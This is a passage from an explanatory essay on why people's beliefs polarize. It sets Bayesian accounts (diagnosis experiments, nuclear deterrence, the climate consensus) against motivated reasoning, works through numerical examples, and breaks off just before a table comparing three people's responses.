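Dr A already thought the patient probably had a Y disease and is now much surer of it, while Dr B has become much surer of an L disease. Yet both multiply their belief in L1 and Y1 by 1.89 and their belief in L2 and Y2 by 0.27, so they update identically on each individual disease. Their updates differ only for the class of disease. Dr A thinks an L disease would probably be L2, which the results make less likely, whereas Dr B thinks it would probably be L1, which they make more likely. The results therefore have a likelihood ratio for the L class of about 0.4 for Dr A and 2.5 for Dr B. The same thing happens in Danenberg's example about the economy and immigration.

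Other results would bring the doctors together. If the tests had said L2 and Y2, both would have ended at exactly 50%.

Dr A decides that the L1 result is probably wrong because L1 is rare, and then becomes more confident of a Y disease. This resembles the mistake that Lord and colleagues found in their students, but it is legitimate because Dr A keeps open the chance that the L1 result is right. A doctor who discarded that result and counted only the other one would lower the probability of the L class to about 10%, when the evidence supports lowering it only to 18%. Fryer, Harms and Jackson model a similar mistake in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. People in their model first use their beliefs to interpret unclear evidence, then update on that interpretation as though it were the evidence. The paper calls this "double updating" and shows that it can polarize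 people who have seen the same information.

### What 417 people did

Jern and colleagues ran the task online with 417 people. Each person saw a chart showing how many of 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms had each disease. The charts were more lopsided than the doctors' figures, to make any effect easier to see. Participants rated which class of disease they thought the patient had, from −100 (certain of one class) to +100 (certain of the other). They then saw two conflicting test results and gave a second rating.

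The test results differed between three conditions. For someone with a chart like Dr B's, the tests in the polarization condition indicated L1 and Y1, which should raise confidence in the L class. In the moderation condition they indicated L2 and Y2, which should lower it. In the control condition, one test indicated only "an L disease" and the other "a Y disease", so they cancelled out. The researchers also told 155 participants that the tests could not both be accurate, and asked them which was more likely to be right.

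| Condition | Correct response | Most common response, with the extra question | Most common response, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | More certain | More certain (43%) | Less certain (40%) |
| Moderation | Less certain | Less certain (63%) | Less certain (52%) |
| Control | No change | No change and less certain (39% each) | No change (42%) |

Only 20% to 22% of people in the control condition became more certain. Significantly more did in the polarization condition, with or without the extra question. Significantly more people became less certain in the moderation condition than in the control. Participants never saw each other's answers, but the chart favoured one class for some of them and the other class for the rest, so two people with opposite charts who both became more certain would have polarized.

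Many answers did not fit the Bayesian account. Even with the extra question, 57% of people in the polarization condition did not become more certain, and without it the most common response was to move in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the control condition, about six in ten people changed their beliefs when the evidence gave them no reason to, mostly by becoming less confident. Jern and colleagues describe their support for the Bayesian account as qualified.

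Their best argument rests on the differences between conditions. Every condition included one result in favour of the participant's first guess, so any participants who wanted that guess to be right, even about an imaginary disease, could have found support each time. People who soften their views whenever evidence conflicts could have done that each time, too. Neither habit explains why the balance of answers shifted with the statistics, but a cruder shortcut might. People could have looked up the two diseases that the tests named and sided with the more common one. With Dr B's figures, this favours L in the polarization condition and Y in the moderation condition, which is the right direction both times. The experiment is good evidence that people used the statistics and that people can diverge without an emotional stake, but it can't show that they did anything like the full calculation.

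### Keeping only two possibilities in mind

Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 American adults, using charts that made one class 65% likely. They told everyone that the tests were right 70% of the time and asked which result was more likely to be accurate. In the polarization condition, 44.8% became more confident of their first diagnosis, compared with 30.5% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 52.7% became less confident, compared with 27.6%.

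They also measured how far people moved. On the scale from −100 to +100, a Bayesian who started at 65% would climb about 35 points in the polarization condition and drop 30 in the moderation condition. Compared with the control group, people in the moderation condition dropped 32 points, but those in the polarization condition rose only 2, a change indistinguishable from zero. More people had become more confident, but either their gains were small or other people's losses cancelled them out. Participants had also overestimated the probability of the likelier class from the start, putting it at 72% on average.

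Gelpí and colleagues think the missing polarization reflects limited mental capacity. Full Bayesian reasoning means keeping track of every possibility, which soon becomes unmanageable outside simple tasks. The particle filter needs less computation. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes it as a procedure that uses a small number of hypotheses. The reasoner draws some hypotheses according to how plausible they seem, weights each by how well it explains the new data, and then draws a new set that favours those with more weight. This comes close to Bayes' rule when there are many hypotheses but is erratic when there are few. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) describes earlier proposals that people often behave as if they held just one hypothesis at a time, so that individuals waver while the average of a group stays roughly sensible.

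A simplified Dr B shows why a short list of hypotheses weakens polarization. Suppose this doctor can think about only two diseases, picks them at random in proportion to how common they are, and may pick the same one twice. About 55% of the time, both will belong to the same class. The test results then can't change the doctor's belief in that class, because the doctor isn't considering any disease from the other class. If the doctor compares L1 with Y2, the results raise belief in the L class from 50% to 88%. Averaged over all possible pairs, belief in the L class rises from 65% to 73%, less than half of the rise to 82% that Bayes' rule requires.

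The actual model also lets the reasoner swap in new hypotheses, and more swaps represent more thought. Gelpí and colleagues compared versions with 2, 10 and 100 hypotheses. The version with two fitted people's answers best, but not by a wide margin. It made the data about nine times as probable as full Bayesian reasoning did, and four or five times as probable as the versions with ten did. A later preprint, *Patterns of belief perseverance and polarization reflect a resource-rational balance*, applies similar models to four past studies and finds that a modest number of hypotheses works best. On average, groups polarized less than the Bayesian benchmark, even though many individuals overreacted to the evidence, as the doctor comparing L1 with Y2 does.

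The model doesn't fully match the results because it shrinks changes in confidence in both directions. With results of L2 and Y2, the simplified Dr B would fall on average only to 57%, when the correct answer is 50%. Real participants lost about as much confidence as they should have in the moderation condition and erred only in the polarization condition, where they failed to gain it. Gelpí and colleagues noticed this imbalance, which also appears in the original experiment, and suggest that people may find it easier to lower their confidence than to raise it when the data are unclear. That may be right, but it is a separate idea from having few hypotheses.

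Mental limits can also polarize people. The philosopher Singer and colleagues simulated groups of people who share their reasons with one another but can't remember them all. Penn Today reports that the groups did not polarize when members forgot reasons at random or forgot the least important ones first, but split into opposed camps when members forgot the reasons that clashed with their other beliefs. Singer and colleagues regard this last strategy as rational for anyone with a limited memory. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) uses models that penalize complicated thinking or restrict memory, and similarly concludes that polarization can result from rational choices within those limits.

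*Can resources save rationality?* (2020) objects that limits might explain why people update badly, but do not obviously explain why they would update in the wrong direction, as in belief polarization. The objection has little force in the medical task, where people should move in opposite directions and the limits only weaken that movement. It matters more for cases like Batson's, if the believers did move the wrong way. In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) replies to similar criticisms by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and argues that such behaviour does not undermine Bayesian accounts.

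### Adding a personal cost

In their second study, Gelpí and colleagues added a motive. They gave 1,206 American adults a story about a problem in their home state: acid lakes, acid soil, a crop pest or a spreading disease. Each problem had four possible causes in two groups, so the arithmetic was the same as in the diagnosis task. The acid in the lakes, for example, might come from one of two chemicals released by human activity or one of two released by geology. Half the participants read that dealing with one group of causes would raise their taxes by 5%, while dealing with the other would cost them nothing.

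Gelpí and colleagues found no detectable difference in how beliefs changed between people who faced the tax and people who did not. If people reason towards what they want, those facing the tax should have resisted evidence for the expensive answer. With about 600 people in each group, the study would probably have detected an average difference of much more than five points on the 200-point scale. The rest of the pattern was the same as before. Compared with the control condition, confidence fell by 11 points in the moderation condition and hardly rose in the polarization condition, and the model with two hypotheses fitted best.

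They also tried models with a motive, in which the reasoner tends to come up with new hypotheses that suit them. These fitted much worse than the best model without a motive, but they cover only one way a motive might work, by influencing which hypotheses come to mind. A motive factor like the one in Thaler's model would change how much the evidence counts, not which hypotheses are considered. Comparing the two halves directly is more informative because it doesn't depend on how the motive works.

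Participants had noticed the tax, since those who read about it rated the proposed responses 17.5 points more likely to affect them personally. Gelpí and colleagues then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and found that personal relevance was linked to people's initial beliefs. Among people who faced no tax, those who found the issue more relevant were less certain before they saw any test results. Among people who faced the tax, those who found the issue more relevant were somewhat more certain, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Liberals and moderates also started out more inclined to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, whichever cause the chart favoured, while conservatives leaned neither way.

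Gelpí and colleagues suggest that stakes may affect which existing beliefs people bring to a question, rather than how they read new evidence. This would fit the political differences, since people seem to have drawn on what they already thought about pollution as well as on the chart. But this reading is tentative because participants rated relevance for themselves, so those who gave high ratings may have differed from the others in many ways. Also, among those facing the tax, people who found the issue more relevant shifted further towards the expensive answer after the tests, which is evidence against a simple wishful-thinking explanation.

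A hypothetical tax is a weak substitute for the motives that matter in politics. Participants knew the problem was made up, and changing their minds could not change their taxes. In Kahan's account, people protect beliefs that keep them in good standing with their friends, but a belief about whether crickets or katydids are eating the crops doesn't affect friendships. The tax may have strengthened the accuracy motive as well as the directional one, because people who expect a bill have a good reason to find out whether they really owe it.

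An unwelcome remedy can still affect beliefs when it touches people's politics. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) found in four studies that Republicans' doubts about environmental science may come partly from how the usual remedies conflict with their values. They found a similar effect among people with liberal views on gun control when the topic was crime. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell told Duke Today (2014). These remedies offended convictions that participants already held, whereas the tax in the later experiment threatened only an imaginary sum of money. The null result is therefore good evidence that a small hypothetical cost does not distort how people read test results, but it is much weaker evidence about people whose loyalties are at stake. Real payments can also affect some people's beliefs. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*,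 Qiao (2026) found that they raised belief in the preferred outcome by about 8 percentage points among people who settle on the single best-fitting explanation, but had almost no effect on those who average over several.

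## Reports of nuclear near-accidents: why whole groups divide

In the diagnosis experiments, the researchers decided who saw which statistics, and so which way each person's opinion should move. People who argue about real policies bring their own background beliefs. For two whole camps to move apart on the same evidence, those beliefs would have to correlate with the opinions that already divide the camps. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) reported an experiment in which two camps did move apart, and concluded that their reasoning was biased.

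### A false alarm that did no harm

The experiment concerned nuclear deterrence, the policy of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Plous divided participants into those who thought the policy made the United States safer and those who thought it made the country less safe. They all read the same article about a real false alarm that had put the United States on a higher state of readiness for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Officials took three minutes to realise the mistake. Afterwards, supporters thought deterrence was safer than they had before, and opponents thought it was more dangerous.

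Sensible people could conclude from the incident Plous chose either that the next malfunction might start a war or, because the safeguards had caught the error, that malfunctions don't start wars. A reader's conclusion depends on an auxiliary belief about whether safety rests mainly on equipment that doesn't break down or on good safeguards for when it does. Benoît and Dubra (2019) point out in *Apparent Bias* that a person could legitimately hold either view, so a supporter and an opponent who move apart after reading the article need not have made a mistake. Plous saw bias in the overall pattern, because supporters generally found the article reassuring and opponents generally found it alarming.

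### Pairs and populations

Benoît and Dubra distinguish pairwise polarization, in which two people move apart, from population polarization, in which a whole group divides systematically along its existing lines. Earlier Bayesian explanations mostly concern pairs. In the vaccine example, Ruth believed in the vaccine and trusted the researchers, while Daniel doubted both, but Bayes' rule does not require those beliefs to go together. If trust in researchers were unrelated to opinions about vaccines, as many pairs would move closer together as would move apart, and the two camps would not polarize.

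The laboratory evidence has the same gap. According to Danenberg, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) provide a simple theoretical example and experimental evidence that people can diverge on one question when they also hold beliefs about a second. This supports the claim that pairs of people can diverge, but Benoît and Dubra note that neither this work nor that of Jern and colleagues addresses when populations diverge.

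Benoît and Dubra construct a population in which many pairs of people polarize but the two camps as a whole do not. Applied to nuclear deterrence, people start out either 67% or 33% confident that deterrence is safe, for reasons unrelated to near-accidents. Each person is also two-thirds sure either that safeguards matter more or that breakdowns do. Everyone then reads a report of a failure that safeguards contained. If safeguards matter more, the report is twice as likely when deterrence is safe as when it isn't, and if breakdowns matter more, it is half as likely.

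| Opinion of deterrence | What matters more for safety | Belief that deterrence is safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | Safeguards | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Supporter | Breakdowns | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| Opponent | Safeguards | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| Opponent | Breakdowns | 33.3% | 28.6% |

A supporter and an opponent polarize if the supporter trusts safeguards and the opponent worries about breakdowns, but they move closer together if those views are swapped. In the example, two-thirds of each camp trust safeguards, so two-thirds of each camp come to favour deterrence more, and a person's starting opinion is unrelated to which way they move. To explain Plous's result, a Bayesian has to say why the people who trusted safeguards were mostly supporters.

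### How earlier incidents sort people into camps

Benoît and Dubra start their explanation with what Plous's participants knew and believed before the experiment. Most already knew about the false alarm, though presumably not in such detail. They had formed their opinions of deterrence partly by interpreting similar incidents.

Suppose that Helen and Martin both begin undecided, at 50%, about whether deterrence is safe. Helen thinks it 80% likely that safeguards matter more, and Martin thinks it 80% likely that breakdowns do. They agree on how probable a report of a contained failure would be in each case:

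| | Deterrence is safe | Deterrence is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards matter more | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Breakdowns matter more | 0.2 | 0.4 |

They hear of a first incident. Helen averages over the two rows and gives the report a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 if deterrence is safe, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her belief rises to 60%. Martin's ratio is the inverse, 2/3, so his belief falls to 40%.

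A psychologist who recruits them now will class Helen as a supporter and Martin as an opponent. Both then read about a second incident, and the same calculation takes Helen to 68% and Martin to 32%. The first report had put them in different camps, and each treated the second much as they had treated the first, although it may look as if each bent the story to suit an existing opinion. In a population of people like Helen and Martin, every supporter becomes more supportive and every opponent more opposed.

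This explanation needs two conditions. The new evidence must be equivocal, Benoît and Dubra's term for evidence that supports the claim under one answer to the auxiliary question and counts against it under the other. The evidence that people saw earlier must also have sorted them in the same direction. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the earlier evidence in the upper row of a table like Helen and Martin's, and *r* and *t* are those in the lower row, the second condition holds when *p*/*q* is greater than *r*/*t*. The earlier evidence then favoured deterrence more strongly for people who trust safeguards, though it need not have counted against deterrence for anyone.

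Benoît and Dubra prove that when everyone has seen the same earlier evidence, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for everyone above some level of belief to raise their belief and everyone below it to lower theirs. If the earlier evidence had sorted people the opposite way, the two groups would move towards each other instead.

They apply the same reasoning to the death penalty experiment, for which Lord and colleagues had chosen studies typical of existing research. The auxiliary question might be why some places adopt the death penalty. If places adopt it because murder is about to rise, a study in which murder rose in one place and fell in another is evidence that the death penalty deters murder, since murder would probably have risen in both places without it. If places adopt it for unrelated political reasons, murder would probably have fallen in both places without it, and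 the same study is slight evidence against deterrence.

In their numerical version, two readers both start at 50% on deterrence, but one gives the rising-murder explanation a 17.1% chance and the other gives it only 1.3%. After one such mixed study, they are at 50.1% and 47.9%. After a second, they are at 53.0% and 46.2%, and everyone in the population who was above 48.5% after the first study has risen, while everyone who was below it has fallen.

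In one respect, this account fits the 1979 students better than the model in which everyone thinks the experts disagree with them. The students probably thought the research supported their own view, as people would if the research had divided them into camps. However, the shifts in the example are much smaller than the changes the students reported, and nobody asked the students why states adopt the death penalty.

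If the second study instead finds that murder rose in both places, the two readers move in opposite directions but the population does not divide. The finding is evidence against deterrence under either explanation. It is also strong evidence that places adopt the death penalty because murder is rising, and the first reader has come to associate that explanation with deterrence being real. For this reader the two effects almost cancel, and confidence rises from 50.1% to 50.2%, while the other reader's falls to 47.7%. But readers who started above 51% or below 47% all become less confident.

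### Which came first, the opinion or the view about safeguards

In Plous's explanation, people already favour deterrence for some reason, and they decide that safeguards are what matters because they want to go on favouring it. Benoît and Dubra propose the reverse order, in which people favour deterrence because they already think that safeguards matter and have heard of safeguards working.

Plous asked participants whether it was more important that the safeguards had worked or that a breakdown had occurred. Those who chose the safeguards became more favourable to deterrence, and those who chose the breakdown became less so. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The same difficulty arises with Plous's finding that opponents of nuclear energy were much more likely to think the Chernobyl accident relevant to the United States. Plous inferred that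 they called it relevant in order to protect their opinion, but people who thought it relevant also had a good reason to become opponents.

Researchers could test which came first by changing people's views about safeguards and observing how they react to later reports. Benoît and Dubra suggest something close to this as a remedy for disagreement. They would give people information on the auxiliary question instead of more evidence on the disputed one. If they are right about the cause, persuading a random half of readers that safeguards matter more should make those readers, including opponents, less worried by the next false alarm. If Plous is right, opponents should resist being persuaded or find another reason for alarm.

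The two explanations could also be true of different periods in a person's life. Helen might have come to trust safeguards years ago because she wanted to feel safe, and have followed Bayes' rule ever since. In the model, people learn about safeguards from honest information, perhaps at school, but Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that experiments of this kind do not examine whether participants' initial opinions are rational. Their argument shows that Plous's participants need not have been biased while reading the article, but it can't rule out that they were biased earlier.

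Benoît and Dubra also challenge some of the better evidence that wishes change beliefs. In Kunda's caffeine study, the women who drank a lot of coffee doubted the article only when it described the disease as serious. But whether the article called the disease serious or harmless, heavy coffee drinkers put their chances of developing it within fifteen years about 30% higher than light drinkers did. They criticised the threatening version more but seem to have believed it just as much. The study is therefore weaker evidence that wishes change beliefs, although it still suggests that wishes affect how people rate an argument.

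### Predictions that could separate the explanations

If people became supporters or opponents because of earlier evidence, a new kind of evidence should not move the two groups further apart. Benoît and Dubra imagine giving Plous's participants two unfamiliar findings. In one, experiments show that people judge risks well, so other countries will avoid provoking a nuclear reply. In the other, brain research shows that people respond emotionally to extreme threats, so their actions are unpredictable. Readers will respond according to which kind of research they trust more, which probably has little to do with their view of safeguards. Some pairs of people would diverge, but supporters as a group should be no more likely than opponents to become more favourable. If people instead interpret mixed evidence in favour of what they want to believe, the two groups should move apart on this evidence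 too.

The existing results are inconclusive. Miller and colleagues found no overall divergence on affirmative action and guessed that the arguments might have been unfamiliar. Benoît and Dubra also cite Munro and Ditto (1997), who gave people arguably unfamiliar evidence about stereotypes of gay people and found that the camps polarized in one experiment but not in another. Plous ran a version with near-accidents that participants had not heard of, and the camps still moved apart. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the kind of evidence was still familiar. But whether a result fits the prediction depends heavily on what counts as a new kind of evidence, which a researcher would have to decide before seeing the results.

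Kahan's nanotechnology experiment is harder for Benoît and Dubra to explain, because earlier evidence could hardly have divided people who had no opinion to begin with. A Bayesian could reply that people on the left and right already differed in some other relevant belief, such as trust in industry. That may be true, but the explanation would then depend on a link between politics and that belief, not on people having seen similar evidence before.

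Benoît and Dubra also predict larger splits among experts, because people who have all studied the same body of evidence should be the most thoroughly sorted into opposing camps. In their example, economists agree that wages change little during a business cycle while employment changes a lot. Some conclude that prices adjust slowly and markets work badly, while others conclude that markets work well and that small changes in pay greatly affect how much people want to work. Another similar cycle would strengthen both opinions. Plous did find marked polarization among participants who were highly involved in the nuclear issue, but this supports the prediction only if those participants were also well informed.

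In the model, people with strong opinions tend to have the firmest auxiliary beliefs, so they should also divide more. Plous found this, and so did Miller and colleagues when they asked people how much their views on the death penalty had changed, but Kuhn and Lao did not find it.

Even consistent results on experts and strong opinions would not show which explanation is right, because motivated reasoning could also produce them. Someone who cares a lot about an issue has a stronger wish to be right, and someone who knows a lot can find more objections to unwelcome evidence, as Taber and Lodge argued. The prediction about new kinds of evidence best distinguishes the two explanations, but it has the least evidence behind it. Benoît and Dubra warn against overstating the support for their theory, because these experiments were not designed to test it.

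### What Bayes' rule still rules out

Bayesians can diverge in some ways, but Baliga and colleagues proved that they can't move in opposite directions on a single scale of answers if they agree on how likely the evidence is under each answer. The theorem uses a strict definition of an upward shift. For every point on the scale, the person must become at least as confident as before that the truth lies at or above that point, and more confident for at least one point.

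To see why this result holds, suppose that experts rate the safety of nuclear energy from 1 to 4, and that everyone gives each rating some chance of being correct. Someone whose beliefs shift upwards can't have become less confident in a 4 or more confident in a 1, so the evidence must be at least as probable under a 4 as under a 1. For a downward shift, it must be at least as probable under a 1 as under a 4. If two people have the same likelihoods but shift in opposite directions, the evidence must therefore be equally probable under both ratings. Repeating the argument for the ratings in between shows that the evidence must be equally probable under every rating, which means that nobody's beliefs change.

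Survey questions are often cruder than this, and Benoît and Dubra use the same four ratings to show that a cruder question can make polarization reappear. Suppose one person gives the ratings 1 to 4 probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and another gives them 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. If both count a 3 or 4 as "safe", their probabilities that nuclear energy is safe are 3/8 and 5/8. Evidence that rules out a 1 and a 4, and is equally probable under a 2 and a 3, moves these to 1/3 and 2/3, so the two people would appear to polarize in a survey that covered only whether nuclear energy was safe. The theorem still holds, because the first person has also ruled out a 1, so their beliefs have not shifted downward on the full scale.

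The theorem also leaves room for divergence on several issues at once, as in Danenberg's example about the economy and immigration. The news that the same side is right on both issues removes half of each person's total probability, so both people double their belief in each combination that remains. The last column would be the same for immigration:

| | Liberal on both | Each of the two mixtures | Conservative on both | Liberal on the economy |
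|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| First person, after | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Second person, before | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Second person, after | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Danenberg considers only two people, but the same arithmetic applies to a population. Suppose someone gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on the economy and 3/8 on immigration, and treats the issues as unconnected. "Liberal on both" and "conservative on both" each have a probability of 15/64, so the news moves this person to exactly one half on each issue. People who already lean the same way on both issues move further in that direction, while those with mixed opinions move to the middle. How far the camps divide therefore depends on how many people already hold matching opinions.

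In Benoît and Dubra's death penalty example, almost everyone agrees on the truth once enough evidence accumulates, although each new mixed study still pushes people with strong opinions apart. In Danenberg's example, the evidence can never distinguish "liberal on both" from "conservative on both", so the disagreement lasts. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two possible answers to each, people can be permanently divided on both only by learning that the same side is right on both, not by learning that a different side is right on each.

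Danenberg suggests that people might learn this lesson as the public comes to see mixed positions as inconsistent. The model's connection to politics is weakest here. People can easily see that politicians hold their opinions in bundles, but that is poor evidence that the correct answers come in the same bundles, as the mathematics requires.

Some patterns remain impossible even with many issues. Suppose two people share the same likelihoods for every combination of answers. If a piece of evidence makes one of them more confident that the conservative answer is right on every issue, and also more confident that it is right on at least one, it can't lower both beliefs in the other person. The argument is the same as for the ends of the rating scale, with "conservative on everything" replacing 4 and "liberal on everything" replacing 1. Permanent divergence is more limited. In the table, both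 people became more confident of "conservative on both", even as they moved apart on each issue. If evidence eventually rules out some combinations without favoring any of the rest, every Bayesian must become more confident of each remaining combination. If two people moved in opposite directions on "conservative on everything" and stayed apart through endless shared evidence, that would therefore count against Bayesian reasoning with shared likelihoods. Surveys seldom test for this because they usually ask about one issue at a time.

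## Climate change and trust in scientists

Benoît and Dubra's explanation of why people split into opposing camps requires an auxiliary belief that correlates with the opinions already dividing them. On climate change, the obvious candidate is trust in climate scientists. People who support unregulated markets tend both to distrust these scientists and to doubt that humans are warming the planet. *Rational Irrationality*, a 2016 paper by Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky (reprinted in Cook's *Closing the Consensus Gap*), reports how learning that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are the cause affected people's trust in the scientists and their belief in human-caused warming.

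### A message that scientists agree

The experiment ran online in early 2013 with 325 Americans and 400 Australians. Only some participants read a short text and graphic explaining the 97% figure. Everyone answered questions about free markets, their trust in climate scientists, whether humans are changing the climate, and how many climate scientists agree that they are.

People who had not read the message thought on average that 57% of scientists agreed, and those who had read it said 91%. Belief in human-caused warming also rose overall. In Australia it rose most among strong supporters of free markets, which narrowed the gap between them and everyone else. In the United States it rose among people with weaker support for free markets, but among the strongest supporters, those who had read the message believed in it less than those who had not. These American readers accepted that scientists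 agree but reported less trust in them. Australians' trust didn't change.

The American result is fragile. Support for free markets accounted for about 26% of the variation in belief that other factors left unexplained, and the message for only about 1%. Free-market views altered the message's effect on belief differently in the two countries, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For trust, the combined analysis shows no clear sign of such a difference, although Cook and Lewandowsky report that separate analyses of each country support their description. They also compared people who had read the message with people who hadn't, so they never observed anyone's belief fall.

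Other experiments have mostly found no such backfire. Van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2015 that a shorter consensus message raised belief more among American conservatives than among liberals. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) tested consensus messages on more than 10,000 people. The messages slightly raised belief in climate change. They worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus, many of whom had right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists.

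### How agreement can count as evidence of collusion

Cook and Lewandowsky explain the American result with a Bayesian network. In the network, support for free markets affects both belief in warming and trust in climate scientists, which together determine how likely a person thinks scientists are to agree. Trust therefore affects this expectation separately from belief in warming, which is necessary for the same evidence to move people in opposite directions.

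Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities in their networks by hand, but Cook and Lewandowsky had a computer search for the eight probabilities that best reproduced the survey answers in each country. They rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as a degree of belief. They took priors from people who had not read the message and posteriors from people who had.

With the American probabilities, someone at the extreme of free-market support starts out 18% confident in human-caused warming and 28% confident that climate scientists are trustworthy. The table shows what Bayes' rule then does with the news that scientists agree:

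| Are humans causing warming? | Are climate scientists trustworthy? | Before | Probability that scientists agree | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.9% | 0.77 | 6.9% |
| Yes | No | 12.8% | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| No | Yes | 22.7% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 59.6% | 0.84 | 91.7% |

Belief in warming falls to 8% and trust to 7%. Most of this person's trust had rested on the belief that the scientists were honest and there was no human-caused warming. In that case, the scientists would almost never have agreed that humans were causing warming, so their agreement leaves collusion as by far the most likely explanation. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the 0.84 as an expectation that scientists will manufacture a consensus or fall into groupthink. The Australian figure is 0.48.

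The fall in belief also depends on the 0.04 in the second row, which Cook and Lewandowsky had not expected to matter much. If untrustworthy scientists would announce a consensus 84% of the time whether or not the warming was real, trust would still fall, to 6%, but belief in warming would rise to 22%. As with Daniel and the vaccine report, distrust alone isn't enough to lower belief in the claim itself. Belief falls in this network only under the odd assumption that untrustworthy scientists would hardly ever agree about warming if it were real. The Australian estimate for the same row is 0.94.

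Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought any of this was. The values 0.04 and 0.84 came from fitting the model to their answers, so the good fit can't confirm that people held these beliefs. It shows that their answers are compatible with Bayes' rule if they had suitable suspicions. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

The network also can't show where the distrust came from. Its arrow from free-market views to trust would look the same whether conservatives had watched scientists campaign for policies they oppose and reasonably came to trust them less, or disliked regulation and found it convenient to doubt the people whose findings seemed to justify it.

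### Disagreement about whom to believe

Many researchers had taken people's rejection of unwelcome climate information as evidence of a directional motive, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the evidence fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about what counts as credible evidence. A conservative who thinks of climate scientists as allies of the Democratic Party may discount their warnings as biased, even while trying to reach an accurate belief.

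In a common type of experiment, which Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) call outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods to every reader but vary whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. Kahan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2011 and found that people judged a climate scientist's expertise partly by whether the scientist's view fit their own outlook. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits what the reader already believes about the climate. As with the death penalty studies, a poor fit can be a legitimate reason for a lower rating.

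The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people want accuracy, a message from a source they trust should persuade them, but if they want a particular answer, they may find a reason to distrust that source too. Even if such a message worked, it would be hard to tell which explanation was right. A Republican politician who accepts climate science might persuade Republicans because they find the politician credible, or because they can now agree with less risk of seeming disloyal.

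Unequal reactions to good and bad news look like better evidence of a motive. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017) told about 300 Americans that many scientists expected the average temperature in the United States to rise at least 6°F by 2100, then asked for their own estimates. Participants next read that prominent scientists had revised the forecast, either down to 1–5°F or up to 7–11°F. People who doubted human-caused climate change lowered their estimates by about 1 degree after the good news and didn't change them after the bad news. Those who firmly believed in it raised their estimates by about 2 degrees after the bad news and lowered them by less than 1 degree after the good news. If both groups heard both kinds of news, they would move further apart.

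A simple preference for good news can't explain this, because the firm believers gave more weight to the bad news. They might have wanted to see their concern vindicated, but trust could also produce the pattern. Suppose a doubter thinks severe warming has a 50% chance. The doubter also thinks that scientists revising a forecast will raise it 90% of the time if severe warming is coming and 70% of the time if it isn't, because alarming forecasts attract attention. A higher forecast then raises the doubter's belief only to 56%, because the doubter expected one either way, while a lower forecast is more surprising and cuts it to 25%. A firm believer who thinks scientists are usually too cautious would instead respond more to a higher forecast. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they expect scientists to announce before showing them the forecast.

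### A motive that looks like a prior

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data. The political scientist Andrew Little has worked out when this happens with motives and priors. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, treats belief as a compromise between accuracy and comfort. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence supports for each possible answer, *p* the probability the person actually gives it, and *v* how much the person likes believing it. The person chooses the values of *p* that maximize

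sum of *p* × *v* − sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The left-hand sum is larger when *p* gives more probability to attractive answers, and the right-hand one is a standard measure of how far *p* is from *q*. The best compromise multiplies each *q* by e^*v* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to using a motive factor like Thaler's, which is 2 if the values of *v* differ by 0.69. Bayes' rule also multiplies and rescales, but it multiplies each answer's probability by the probability of the evidence if that answer is true. Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* also adds the value of a belief to Bayesian inference, and describes motivated reasoning as similar to an unconscious decision.

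Suppose Grace and Paul are asked whether recent warming is mostly natural. Grace's information supports even odds, but she would like the answer to be yes and has a motive factor of 2, so she says 2 to 1. Paul has no such wish, but his information supports odds of 2 to 1, so he says the same. If a new study finds something three times as likely under natural warming as under human-caused warming, both go to 6 to 1. If it instead finds something four times as likely under human-caused warming, both go to 1 to 2, and their answers will continue to match whatever evidence follows.

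Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, say that a motive that affects only the prior is nearly impossible to detect with any experiment. They add that it does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence will bring the beliefs of people with different motives together. When a motive acts again on every message, its effect builds up. After five reports that carry no information, Grace, whose motive works this way, would have gone from even odds to 32 to 1, while Paul, whose motive affects only his prior, would still be at 2 to 1.

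The same equivalence covers trust. Little distinguishes core beliefs, which people care about for their own sake, from auxiliary beliefs, which they distort only to make a core belief more plausible. Suppose the available evidence supports a 50% chance of human-caused warming and an 80% chance that climate scientists are honest. Honest scientists would agree that humans are warming the planet 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Dishonest ones would say so 80% of the time either way. The table shows how three people respond to the news that scientists agree:

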